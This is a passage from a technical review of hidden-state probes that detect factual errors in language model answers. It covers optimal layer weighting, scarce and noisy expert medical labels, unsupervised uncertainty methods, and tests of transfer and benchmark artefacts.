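### Fisher's optimal weights

If some layers are better than others, a weighted average should beat a plain one. The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out the best weights in 1936. Among all weighted sums of the layer scores, the highest pooled SNR comes from

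w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where δ is now the list of gaps, one per layer, and Σ is the covariance matrix. This matrix holds the variance of each layer's scores and the covariance of each pair of layers, averaged over the right and wrong groups.

If the scores of two layers, A and B, each have a standard deviation of 1, the weights are proportional to d(A) − r·d(B) for A and d(B) − r·d(A) for B. Suppose A has an SNR of 1.4 and B has an SNR of 1.0.

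| | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SNR of layer A alone | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| SNR of the plain average | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| Optimal weights, A to B | 3 to 1 | 5 to −1 |
| SNR with optimal weights | 1.44 | 1.41 |

At the higher correlation, layer B gets a negative weight even though it contains a useful signal, because subtracting a little of B's score from A's removes enough shared noise to outweigh the lost signal. The optimal weights change greatly with the correlation, but the SNR they achieve hardly does. This makes it risky to rely on an estimated correlation. A researcher who estimated it as 0.8 when it was really 0.5 would weight A and B 5 to −1 and get an SNR of 1.31, which is worse than both the plain average and layer A alone.

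Expressing each layer's score in log-odds reduces the need for weights. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in both groups, the gap between the group means of a calibrated log-odds score equals its variance, as Guo and colleagues note. For uncorrelated layers, Fisher's weight is this gap divided by the variance. The weight is therefore 1 for every layer, and a plain average of log-odds is optimal. Other weights might still do better, mainly because of correlations between layers.

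### How much better weights could do

Guo and colleagues derived an exact expression for the most that weighting could add. Their Fisher ratio, R, is the SNR with optimal weights divided by the SNR of the depth mean. It is never below 1, and satisfies

R² = χ² + (1 − t)² / (1 − θ).

The depth mean is the average of the scores from all layers. A contrast is a weighted sum of the scores whose weights add up to zero, such as the average score of the late layers minus the average score of the early ones. Any weighted sum of layer scores is a multiple of the depth mean plus a contrast.

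- χ is the SNR of the best contrast divided by the SNR of the depth mean.
- θ is the share of the depth mean's variance within the groups that a linear prediction from the contrasts can explain.
- t is the share of the depth mean's gap between right and wrong answers that is lost when this prediction is subtracted from it.

Optimal weights can thus improve on the mean in two ways. They can use the contrasts as evidence in their own right, which gives the χ² term, and they can use them to subtract noise from the depth mean, which gives the other term. After this subtraction, the mean is uncorrelated with the contrasts, so the two squared SNRs add.

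For Llama-3.1-8B on HELM, χ was 0.61, θ was 0.37 and t was 0.33. Subtracting the predictable part of the depth mean would remove 37% of its variance but also 33% of its gap, leaving 0.71 of its squared SNR. Adding χ² (0.37) gives 1.08, so R is 1.04. R would have been 1.17 if the contrasts had been unrelated to the mean (θ and t both zero), so most of what the contrasts could add is already in the mean.

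The other combinations of model and benchmark gave similar results, with R between 1.02 and 1.12. The contrasts contained a signal, since χ ranged from 0.56 to 1.09, but it overlapped heavily with the signal in the mean. This would happen if a single underlying signal were stronger in some layers than in others, because the difference between a strong layer and a weak one would also measure that signal.

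These values of R come from the training data and overstate the gain. On new examples, the gain was smaller in all 18 combinations, and for Llama-3.1-8B on HELM it fell from 4% to 0.1%. The depth mean kept at least 91.7% of the fitted Fisher score's SNR on new examples, and their AUROCs differed by at most 0.72 points. The depth mean had the higher AUROC in 12 of the 18 combinations, including the one with the largest difference.

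However, a higher SNR does not always mean a higher AUROC. The figure of 91.7% comes from Qwen2.5-32B on TrueFalse, where the Fisher score had the higher SNR but the mean had the higher AUROC, 98.51% against 98.49%. The normal formula was least accurate on TrueFalse. Across all the benchmarks, its predictions differed from the measured AUROCs by 0.2 to 1.6 points, more than most of the differences between the two methods.

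### What learned weights cost

Computing Fisher's weights for m layers requires estimating m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances, which is 528 for 32 layers and 2,080 for 64. The formula then inverts the covariance matrix, which magnifies estimation errors along directions where the scores hardly vary.

Guo and colleagues measured this effect by estimating the weights from smaller and smaller parts of the training data. With one sixteenth of the data, the HELM experiments had only about 75 examples of the rarer class. The table shows how many points the Fisher score's AUROC then fell below the plain mean's.

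| Model | Layers | Numbers to estimate | HaluEval2 | TrueFalse | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 406 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 528 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 528 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 | 820 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 1,176 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 2,080 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 9.2 |

On HaluEval2 and HELM, the loss grew with the number of layers. The losses on TrueFalse were much smaller, partly because it had about twice as many training examples and a very strong signal. As the training sample shrank, the R estimated from it rose to between 1.12 and 1.59, so the weights appeared to improve while performing worse on new examples.

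Shrinkage removes most of this loss. It replaces the estimated covariance matrix with a blend,

(1 − α)Σ + α·v·I,

where v is the average variance of the layers and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Raising α pulls the covariances towards zero and the variances towards their average. At α = 1, the method ignores correlations altogether and weights each layer by its gap.

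With the best α, the Fisher score did slightly better than the plain mean even with one sixteenth of the data, by 0.01 to 0.58 points. With all the data, its advantage averaged 0.24 points and never exceeded 0.79. These are best-case figures, because Guo and colleagues chose α on the same examples they used to measure performance. With one sixteenth of the data, the best values of α were between 0.55 and 1, so the weights worked well only when they relied little on the estimated covariances.

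These experiments reduced only the data used to choose the weights. The probes at each layer still had all their training examples, so the results do not show how the depth mean would perform if the whole detector had only a few dozen labels. The probes themselves would then be less accurate.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to learned weights. Guo and colleagues estimated the gaps and covariances from the probes' scores on the same examples used to train them, so Fisher's formula may have given overfitted probes too much weight. Estimating the weights from examples the probes had not seen would make the test fairer.

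### An old result about equal weights

Psychologists have found that equal weights are hard to beat. Dawes's 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared equal weights with weights fitted by regression. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes for three of his examples. The fitted weights were tested on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

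| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights outperformed equal weights only in the example with the most people per predictor. Dawes reports that they generally need 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do so, though the number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors are correlated.

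By this rule of thumb, a model with 32 layers would need 480 to 640 labelled examples. But Llama-3.1-8B had about 75 examples per layer on HELM, and fitted weights still did no better than the plain mean. The amount of data needed depends on how much weighting can improve on the plain mean, and here the optimal weights were expected to improve SNR by only 4%.

Dawes explains the success of equal weights by a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones produce almost the same predictions. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 even when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, as two layers might, the sums have a correlation of 0.98.

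Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, says equal weights are appropriate when the predictors are positively correlated and all point in the same direction, so that a higher score always favours the same outcome. He advises dropping predictors whose direction is unclear. Layer probes usually meet these conditions on familiar data, because training gives each probe the right direction.

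The case for equal weights across layers does not extend to the weights inside a probe, because the individual numbers in a hidden state do not meet the conditions for it. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the difference-of-means direction, which ignores correlations between those numbers, had an average AUROC of 0.834. Correcting it with a shrunken covariance matrix raised this to 0.920, and regularised logistic regression reached 0.952. But when they rescaled the hidden states to remove all correlations before fitting the same logistic regression, AUROC fell to 0.790, because the rescaling amplified noise. Correlations within a layer therefore matter a great deal, but using them safely requires strong regularisation.

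### When the plain average fails

Probes that reverse on new material break the condition about direction. In the experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes from seven early layers reversed on negated sentences. Suppose seven of the 32 layers in the first example reverse at full strength while the correlation stays at 0.8. The average gap then falls to 18/32 of its former size, and the AUROC of the depth mean drops from 0.865 to 0.73, well below the 0.839 of a single good layer.

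Equal weights also fail when a layer is useful only for removing noise. *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) traces this idea to Paul Horst, who noticed in 1941 that a variable unrelated to an outcome can still help predict it if the variable correlates with other predictors. For example, an early layer's score might reflect an answer's wording but not its truth, while a later layer's score reflects both. If the later layer has an SNR of 1.4, the early one an SNR of 0, and their correlation is 0.8, the plain average has an AUROC of only 0.70. Fisher's weights subtract the effect of the wording and reach 0.95. The small Fisher ratios that Guo and colleagues measured suggest that their data contained no case this extreme, but other tasks and models could differ.

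The theorem covers only weighted sums. A detector might also learn that a sudden change between layers signals an error, whatever the average score. Guo and colleagues tested this by giving a classifier the mean score across layers, along with the scores' slope, range, total movement up and down, and difference between late and middle layers. This raised AUROC by at most 0.6 points over the mean alone. A larger set of inputs, with every layer's score and every change between neighbouring layers, sometimes did worse than the mean alone, by up to one point.

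## Training a detector when expert labels are scarce

Guo and colleagues always trained their probes on thousands of labelled examples. A medical detector may have only a few hundred labels in total, or fewer, because judging medical answers takes experts' time. Experts also miss errors and disagree with one another.

### What a medical label costs and how reliable it is

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how well people find errors in medical text. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split each answer into sections at the line breaks. Twenty annotators read the answers first: eight medical experts, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then checked the same sections. The 834 disputed sections, mainly those where annotators disagreed with one another or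 with GPT-5, went to two groups of adjudicators, general practitioners paid $130 an hour and fact-checkers paid about $30 an hour.

| Who looked for errors | Errors found, by the practitioners' verdicts | Errors found, by the fact-checkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A single first-pass annotator | 21% | 20% |
| – AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
| – Students | 22% | 23% |
| – Medical experts | 12% | 11% |
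| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5, later runs (median of nine) | 67% | 74% |

The later runs test GPT-5 more fairly, because its original verdicts helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. The medical experts may have done worst because they could rely on memory, while students and AI researchers had to look up at least one source per answer. The three groups also read different sections, so the comparison is rough.

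The adjudicators' method probably makes the first-pass annotators look somewhat worse than they were. Adjudicators read the comments of whoever had flagged a section, and in 8% of cases these comments led a practitioner to change "no error" to "error". They also counted faulty references, which the first-pass annotators were told not to check. But many of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their initial judgements, before reading any comments, the practitioners found an error that would hinder a patient's actions or understanding. Nobody adjudicated the sections that both the annotators and GPT-5 had passed, except for some with planted errors, so the reference labels are probably incomplete.

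The practitioners did not agree much either. When two of them judged the same section, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance because nearly all their verdicts were "error". Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.05. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), physicians marked errors in step-by-step medical reasoning and agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps. This is only slightly higher than 81%, but Cohen's kappa, a similar measure to alpha, was 0.69. That implies the physicians would have agreed on only about 51% of steps by chance, so they must have marked steps as right and wrong about equally often. The errors had also been inserted deliberately, and may be easier to recognise than a chatbot's own.

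Cecil and Freedman told first-pass annotators to give up on an unfamiliar answer after about ten minutes of searching. If a label took that long on average, 200 labels would take a practitioner 33 hours and cost about $4,300. Getting a second opinion on each would double the cost.

Examination questions need less expert labelling because they come with an answer key, but keys contain mistakes too. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a way to find them in MedQA. Reviewers answered each question, then saw the official answer and said whether it changed their minds. A question had a label error if they still rejected the official answer, and was ambiguous if they accepted more than one option.

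The problem can be much larger when people write the answer key with an AI system's help. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests how well models compute clinical risk scores from patient notes. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the values and a script to calculate the scores. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. Ye and colleagues had five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each score without seeing the official answer, and generally accepted a new label only if at least four runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original in 10.

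### What wrong labels do to a detector

Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled "wrong" are really right, and a share b of those labelled "right" are really wrong. If the mislabelled answers are otherwise typical of their true group, the measured AUROC is

0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5).

The practitioners judged that about 40% of the sections in Cecil and Freedman's data contained errors. Of the sections that a single first-pass annotator flagged, 13% contained no error. That annotator also missed 79% of the errors, so about 35% of the sections labelled "right" contained one. Scored against these labels, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.66, or about 0.69 with labels from a later GPT-5 run.

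Precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, can fall far more. First-pass annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections. GPT-5's precision was 2% when measured against their unanimous verdicts, but 90% against the adjudicated reference. Cecil and Freedman found a similar gap in MedExpert, an existing dataset in which annotators had marked errors in chatbot answers. Of 65 sections that GPT-5 flagged but the dataset treated as correct, practitioners found errors in 51.

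Random labelling mistakes do less damage to training. They multiply the difference between the two groups' average hidden states by the same factor, 1 − a − b, which makes the difference vector shorter but doesn't change its direction. The chance variation in the averages stays about the same size, so the probe needs roughly 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many labels to be as accurate as it would be with error-free labels. This is about 3.7 times as many with first-pass labels and 2.6 times as many with GPT-5's.

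But real labelling mistakes are rarely random. Annotators presumably catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones, so a probe trained on their labels learns to detect the errors they already notice. A test set labelled by the same people would hide this problem, because they would mark subtly wrong answers as correct. When expert time is limited, it is therefore more useful for labelling the test set than the training set.

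### How few labels mislead the choice of layer

A small sample gives an imprecise AUROC. With n right and n wrong answers and a true AUROC of A, a standard approximation for the standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²,

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For a true AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.03 with 100 of each and 0.07 with 20 of each.

Choosing the layer with the highest measured AUROC turns this imprecision into an upward bias. If a model has 32 layers and the probe at each one has a true AUROC of exactly 0.80, the highest of 32 independent measurements will average 2.07 standard errors (SE) above that value. In practice the measurements are correlated because the layers are tested on the same answers. If the correlation between layers is r, the average excess shrinks to 2.07 × SE × √(1 − r).

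| Right and wrong answers | Standard error | Apparent AUROC of the best layer, r = 0.5 | Apparent AUROC of the best layer, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of each | 0.071 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 100 of each | 0.031 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 500 of each | 0.014 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

With 20 of each, a researcher could report an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.90 for a detector that will achieve 0.80 in use. The remedy is to choose the layer using only the training data in each cross-validation fold, so that the test answers don't influence the choice.

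This gives an honest score but doesn't prevent a bad choice. To see how much accuracy that costs, suppose that the layers' true AUROCs vary with a standard deviation τ of 0.03. The best of 32 layers is then on average 0.062 better than a random one. This is a realistic gap: on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues measured 0.940 for the oracle layer and 0.879 for a random layer. If s = SE × √(1 − r) is the part of the measurement error that differs between layers, the layer that looks best beats a random one by

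2.07 × τ² / √(τ² + s²).

At r = 0.8, this is 0.043 with 20 answers of each kind and 0.056 with 100. A layer chosen using 20 of each falls about 0.019 short of the oracle layer, and one chosen using 100 of each falls 0.006 short. On TruthfulQA, always taking the middle layer fell 0.016 short. By this rough calculation, a few dozen labels are too few to improve on the middle layer, but about 200 are enough.

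The formula may overstate the loss in performance, because neighbouring layers usually perform alike and the wrong layer is often nearly as good as the best one. It may also understate the loss, since cross-validation has to train a probe for every layer on part of an already small sample, which adds noise that the formula leaves out.

Averaging all layers avoids having to choose among them. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it did about as well overall as using the middle layer, and LayerMix did better than both. LayerMix still has to rank the layers, but because it uses five, one wrongly chosen layer matters less than it would if the detector used only one. Ranking layers by pooled SNR instead of cross-validated AUROC scattered the five chosen layers through the network and lowered the mean AUROC from 0.954 to 0.943.

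All these figures come from thousands of labels. With only a few dozen labels, averaging a fixed band of layers around the middle might work best, because the band can be chosen without labels and leaves out the weak layers at both ends. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested this.

### How many labels a probe needs

Having enough labels to train the probe probably matters more than choosing the right layer. Take the idealised hidden states from the discussion of cosines: 4,096 independent numbers with a standard deviation σ of 1, and class averages a distance δ of 4 apart. A difference-of-means probe with n examples per class has a pooled SNR of about

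(δ/σ) × δ / √(δ² + 2dσ²/n),

where d is 4,096. Its AUROC is 0.71 with 20 examples per class, 0.87 with 100 and 0.98 with 500. Going from 20 to 100 examples adds about 0.17, far more than the 0.02 or so at stake in the choice of layer. Real probes should need fewer labels than this idealised case suggests.

Fitting fewer weights also helps when labels are scarce. Lee and colleagues compared regularised logistic regression on the full hidden state with a probe based on partial least squares, which first reduces the hidden state to a few numbers. The first number is the hidden state's position along the difference of means, and each further number is its position along another direction that varies with the labels. With three numbers, the partial least squares probe beat logistic regression up to 200 labelled examples, but logistic regression was better from 500 onwards.

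Restricting the probe makes it less accurate once labels are plentiful. On the complete training sets, a probe with two numbers had a mean AUROC of 0.910 and one with five numbers had 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the full probe. The number of labels at which the full probe overtakes the restricted ones is an average over six combinations of model and dataset, none of them medical, so a hospital with 300 labels should try both kinds.

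It is harder to predict whether reading many layers helps more or less when labels are few. With fewer labels, each probe is less accurate, which leaves more error for averaging to cancel. But probes trained on the same few answers also pick up the same chance patterns, and averaging can't remove errors they share. An experiment could settle this by training on 25, 50, 100, 200 and 500 expert-labelled answers and comparing the middle layer, a layer chosen by cross-validation and the average across layers at each size. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind for medical answers.

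### Labels from an AI judge

An AI judge can label thousands of answers for the price of a few expert opinions. On Cecil and Freedman's data, GPT-5 was a better source of labels than a single human annotator, but it still missed between a fifth and a third of the errors, including some that people had caught.

The main danger is that the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. Ye and colleagues tested how such mistakes affect training, though in language models rather than probes. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding one for matching the original MedCalc-Bench labels and the other for matching labels the researchers had recomputed. On the 50 cases that physicians had solved, where the two sets of labels differed most, the first copy averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 test cases with recomputed labels, but those labels came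 from the same process as the second copy's training labels. On other medical tests, the gap was about one point.

Agreement between several runs of a judge offers limited protection against wrong labels. Ye and colleagues point out that their five runs shared one model and one set of instructions, so all five could misread a scoring rule in the same way. The judge and the model under test could also have learned the same misconception, in which case the judge would label the model's error as correct and a detector trained on that label would learn to accept the error.

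Both studies used AI to choose which cases the experts reviewed. This is efficient for correcting labels but unsuitable for estimating a detector's accuracy. The original MedCalc-Bench labels matched the physicians' answers in only 20% of the 50 disputed cases, although most of the benchmark's labels were probably right. Estimating performance on ordinary cases also requires expert labels for a random sample.

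### Unlabelled answers and contrast pairs

Some methods try to find the truth direction without any labels. *HaloScope*, which derives rough labels from the main directions of variation in unlabelled answers, works only if truthfulness is one of the main ways the answers differ. In Lee and colleagues' data, the difference between right and wrong answers accounted for less than 3% of the variance. HaloScope had a mean AUROC of 0.606 on this data, but it was designed for model-generated answers, and Lee and colleagues tested it on supplied ones. TSV, which combines some labelled answers with estimated labels for the rest, reached 0.710.

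Unlabelled answers may still help simplify the hidden states. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues trained a supervised classifier on the five directions along which the hidden states vary most and obtained an AUROC of 0.795. With 100 directions, a supervised classifier reached 0.925, close to the 0.940 of the full probe at the oracle layer. Finding these directions takes no labels, so a clinic could compute them from thousands of unlabelled answers and use its few expert labels to fit 100 weights instead of 4,000. It remains to be tested whether a small label set is enough to fit 100 weights.

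Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies on logic instead of variance. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, describe how it works. The model reads each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). A linear probe turns each hidden state into a probability p, and training minimises the average of

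[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the answers should be right. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0.

Properties other than truth can satisfy both terms of the loss. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the statement mentions a drug, and does the reverse for all other statements. Its loss is zero, but it has learned nothing about truth. A linear probe can do this only if the hidden states encode the right combination of drug mention and answer, but the training objective doesn't favour truth over such a property. Replacing every p with 1 − p also leaves the loss of a perfectly consistent probe unchanged, so a researcher needs at least a few labels to tell which end of the direction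 means "true".

Sadiekh and colleagues tested how CCS responds to negation, using pairs of harmful and harmless statements in 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which should worsen the probe's scores if the probe depends on the meaning of the negation. Scores worsened only in the models that the researchers classified as having well-aligned representations, so a CCS score may not depend on what a sentence means.

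CCS performed poorly as an error detector in both recent comparisons. Lee and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) reports that CCS correctly classified 63% of simple factual statements but only 54% of biomedical ones.

### The model's own uncertainty

A model that is unsure of an answer often gives different answers when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score that needs no labels. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, putting two answers in one group if each implied the other. The semantic entropy is

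−Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of group c. A simpler version uses the share of the sampled answers in each group and worked about as well.

In one of their examples, a model was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and it sometimes answered KRAS G12D instead of the correct KRAS G12C. If seven of ten answers were G12C and three were G12D, the entropy (with natural logarithms) would be 0.61. If all ten were G12C, it would be 0, even if the model worded them differently. Ordinary entropy, computed over the exact text, would count those differences in wording as uncertainty.

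Across 30 combinations of model and task, including biomedical questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. A supervised logistic regression on the model's final hidden state scored 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. A method that needs no labels can therefore beat a supervised probe, but this probe was not a strong one because it read only the last layer, which is rarely the best.

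Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. If the model answered G12D all ten times, the entropy would again be 0, and the error would pass as a confident answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects arbitrary errors, not consistent ones that the model learned from its training data. In medicine, a model that learned an outdated dose or a common misconception could repeat it every time.

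Sampling ten answers also takes more compute per question. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduce this compute by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. The model then needs to sample repeatedly only to produce the training data. But such a probe learns to give low scores to consistent errors, because their semantic entropy was low in the training data.

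Srey and colleagues used a different measure of uncertainty in their method, IRIS. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason step by step about whether a statement was correct and then to state its confidence as a number. They then trained a small neural network to predict this number from the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning. To limit the effect of bad labels, they mixed each stated confidence with the network's current prediction and used a loss function that penalises overconfidence.

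The table shows the percentage of statements each method classified correctly. The method in the last column uses the same hidden states as IRIS but trains on true labels.

| Statements | Asking the model directly | CCS | IRIS | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts (True-False) | 85.4 | 63.2 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| HaluEval2, five topics | 63.7 | 56.9 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| – biomedical topic only | 59.9 | 53.6 | 59.6 | 72.9 |
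| HELM | 60.2 | 56.8 | 68.4 | 77.8 |

On simple facts, where the model's confidence is usually justified, IRIS did nearly as well as a detector trained on true labels. On the biomedical statements, it did no better than asking the model directly. Training on true labels would have added 13 points there, the largest gap among the five HaluEval2 topics. With about 150 test statements per topic, each figure has a standard error of around 4 points, but a 13-point gap is too large to dismiss, which suggests that expert labels are most valuable in fields such as biomedicine, where they are hardest to get.

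Another result suggests that the biomedical confidence labels were poor. IRIS classified 65.7% of biomedical statements correctly after Srey and colleagues trained it on education statements. That was 6 percentage points more than after training on biomedical statements, though the difference could be noise.

IRIS needs little training data. With only 32 unlabelled statements, it was 84.6% accurate on simple facts, and using more than 128 added little. With 32 statements that the language model generated, it reached 86.3%. IRIS reads the last layer, although the middle layer was better on average. Srey and colleagues also tried a small trainable module that combined all layers, but it did not improve accuracy. A plain average of separate probes has fewer weights to learn and might do better with so little data.

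### Labels borrowed from another field

Another option is to train a probe on plentiful labels from one field and adjust it with a few from the target field. This works better when right and wrong answers differ in the same way in both fields. Lee and colleagues found that difference-of-means directions from different datasets had an average cosine of only about 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. The direction therefore changed far less between topics within one dataset than between datasets, which also differ in the kind of error and the format of the text.

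Lee and colleagues then used 500 labelled examples from a new dataset to adapt probes for Mistral-7B to it. The adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.703, ranging from 0.641 to 0.746, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on that dataset. Lee and colleagues describe this as rapid recovery, but 500 labels are a lot for such a modest result. At ten minutes per label and $130 an hour, they would cost nearly $11,000. The comparison also leaves out probes trained only on those 500 labels, which could have done better than the adapted ones.

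## Tests of transfer and of benchmark artefacts

Nearly all the AUROCs so far come from probes that researchers trained and tested on examples built in the same way. A probe can score well on such a test without detecting correctness. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, for instance, the probe can separate them by length. A feature that predicts the label only because of how the test was built is a benchmark artefact. Researchers look for artefacts by checking how well the text alone predicts the labels. They also run transfer tests, in which they train a probe on one dataset and test it on another.

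### From supplied answers to generated ones

For a working detector, the most important transfer is from answers that a dataset supplies to answers that the model writes. Lee and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 TruthfulQA examples, 447 of them right and 370 wrong. They scored the model's own answers with the difference-of-means direction from supplied answers and got an AUROC of 0.477. This is statistically indistinguishable from chance, because a useless detector's AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 with this many answers. The direction computed from the generated answers was almost perpendicular to the original one (cosine −0.095).

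Lee and colleagues compare the AUROC of 0.477 on generated answers with 0.943 on supplied answers, but the 0.943 comes from a regularised probe on the full hidden state. In the base version of the model, the difference-of-means direction alone scored 0.815 on supplied answers. The like-for-like fall is therefore from about 0.82 to 0.48, which is still a complete loss of signal. The pilot covers one model and one dataset, and it does not show how well a probe trained on the generated answers would do. Other researchers have trained useful probes on generated answers, so the signal is probably there but in a different direction.

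One possible reason is that the model often assigns low probability to a supplied wrong answer, so a probe can do well by detecting unlikely text. The model assigns high probability to most of its own answers, right or wrong, so this clue largely disappears.

Transfer does not always fail this badly. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on supplied statements, and it still had an AUROC of 0.76 on statements that OPT-6.7b wrote. Their training and test examples were all single factual statements, so the two sets differed less.

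### How much the text alone gives away

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets to find out how many high scores come from artefacts. They ran every method on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other models. They report that four of the datasets put both a right and a wrong answer into the prompt. The other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain freely written responses that human experts or an AI judge labelled afterwards.

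Hussain and Kantarcioglu's main control is a score based on the similarity of the answers' wording, with no access to the model. They flagged any method whose AUROC was within 0.05 of this text-only score's AUROC. They also required methods with an AUROC above 0.85 to pass two statistical checks. The first resampled the test examples 1,000 times to get a confidence interval, whose lower end had to be above 0.80. The second shuffled the labels 30 times to confirm that the AUROC then fell to about 0.5.

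The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is a logistic version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier that uses one layer, chosen by cross-validation. DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method. It takes hidden states from four layers between 60% and 85% of the model's depth, averages each layer's states over the response's tokens, and trains a logistic probe on the differences between layers.

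| Dataset | Text alone | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu (medical) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

On HaluEval, wording alone separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. When the model wrote its own answers to the same questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute most of the earlier performance to the wording artefact. But the model's own errors may also be harder to detect than those supplied with the benchmark, so wording may not account for the whole fall.

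Only three results passed every check, all on HaluBench. They came from DRIFT, from a probe that compares hidden states before and after the answer (0.97), and from a combination of four methods (0.96). SAPLMA is not among them, although its AUROC of 0.91 is also well above the text-only score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the only consistently reliable methods they tested. Both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across the twelve models, but on TruthfulQA SAPLMA averaged 0.71 and DRIFT 0.67. Neither beat chance on RAGTruth, where the errors are claims that the retrieved documents do not support.

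The individual figures may be unreliable because the paper contradicts itself in several places. It describes the text-only score on HaluBench as about 0.50, but its results give 0.77. If the higher figure is right, wording could account for about two thirds of the above-chance performance there. DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main results but 0.89 in the verification. The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39. The formula for the text-only score is also puzzling because it gives one number for each pair of answers, which cannot by itself rank the right answer against the wrong one. The general warning is still plausible, and a simple word-based classifier could test it on any dataset with little effort.

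Lee and colleagues, who also used HaluEval and TruthfulQA, ran a narrower check on the effect of answer length. Length predicted an answer's label with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61, and removing its effect changed their probes' scores by at most 0.003. This rules out length as the explanation for the probes' high AUROCs, but it does not rule out choice of words.

### Labels that remove the shortcut

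Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove such clues through the labels. Their probe predicts whether an appended "True" or "False" fits the model's answer.

| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Fits |
| Right | False | Doesn't fit |
| Wrong | True | Doesn't fit |
| Wrong | False | Fits |

All four combinations are equally common, so neither the question-answer pair nor the appended word predicts the label by itself. To beat chance, the probe has to detect how the word relates to the answer.

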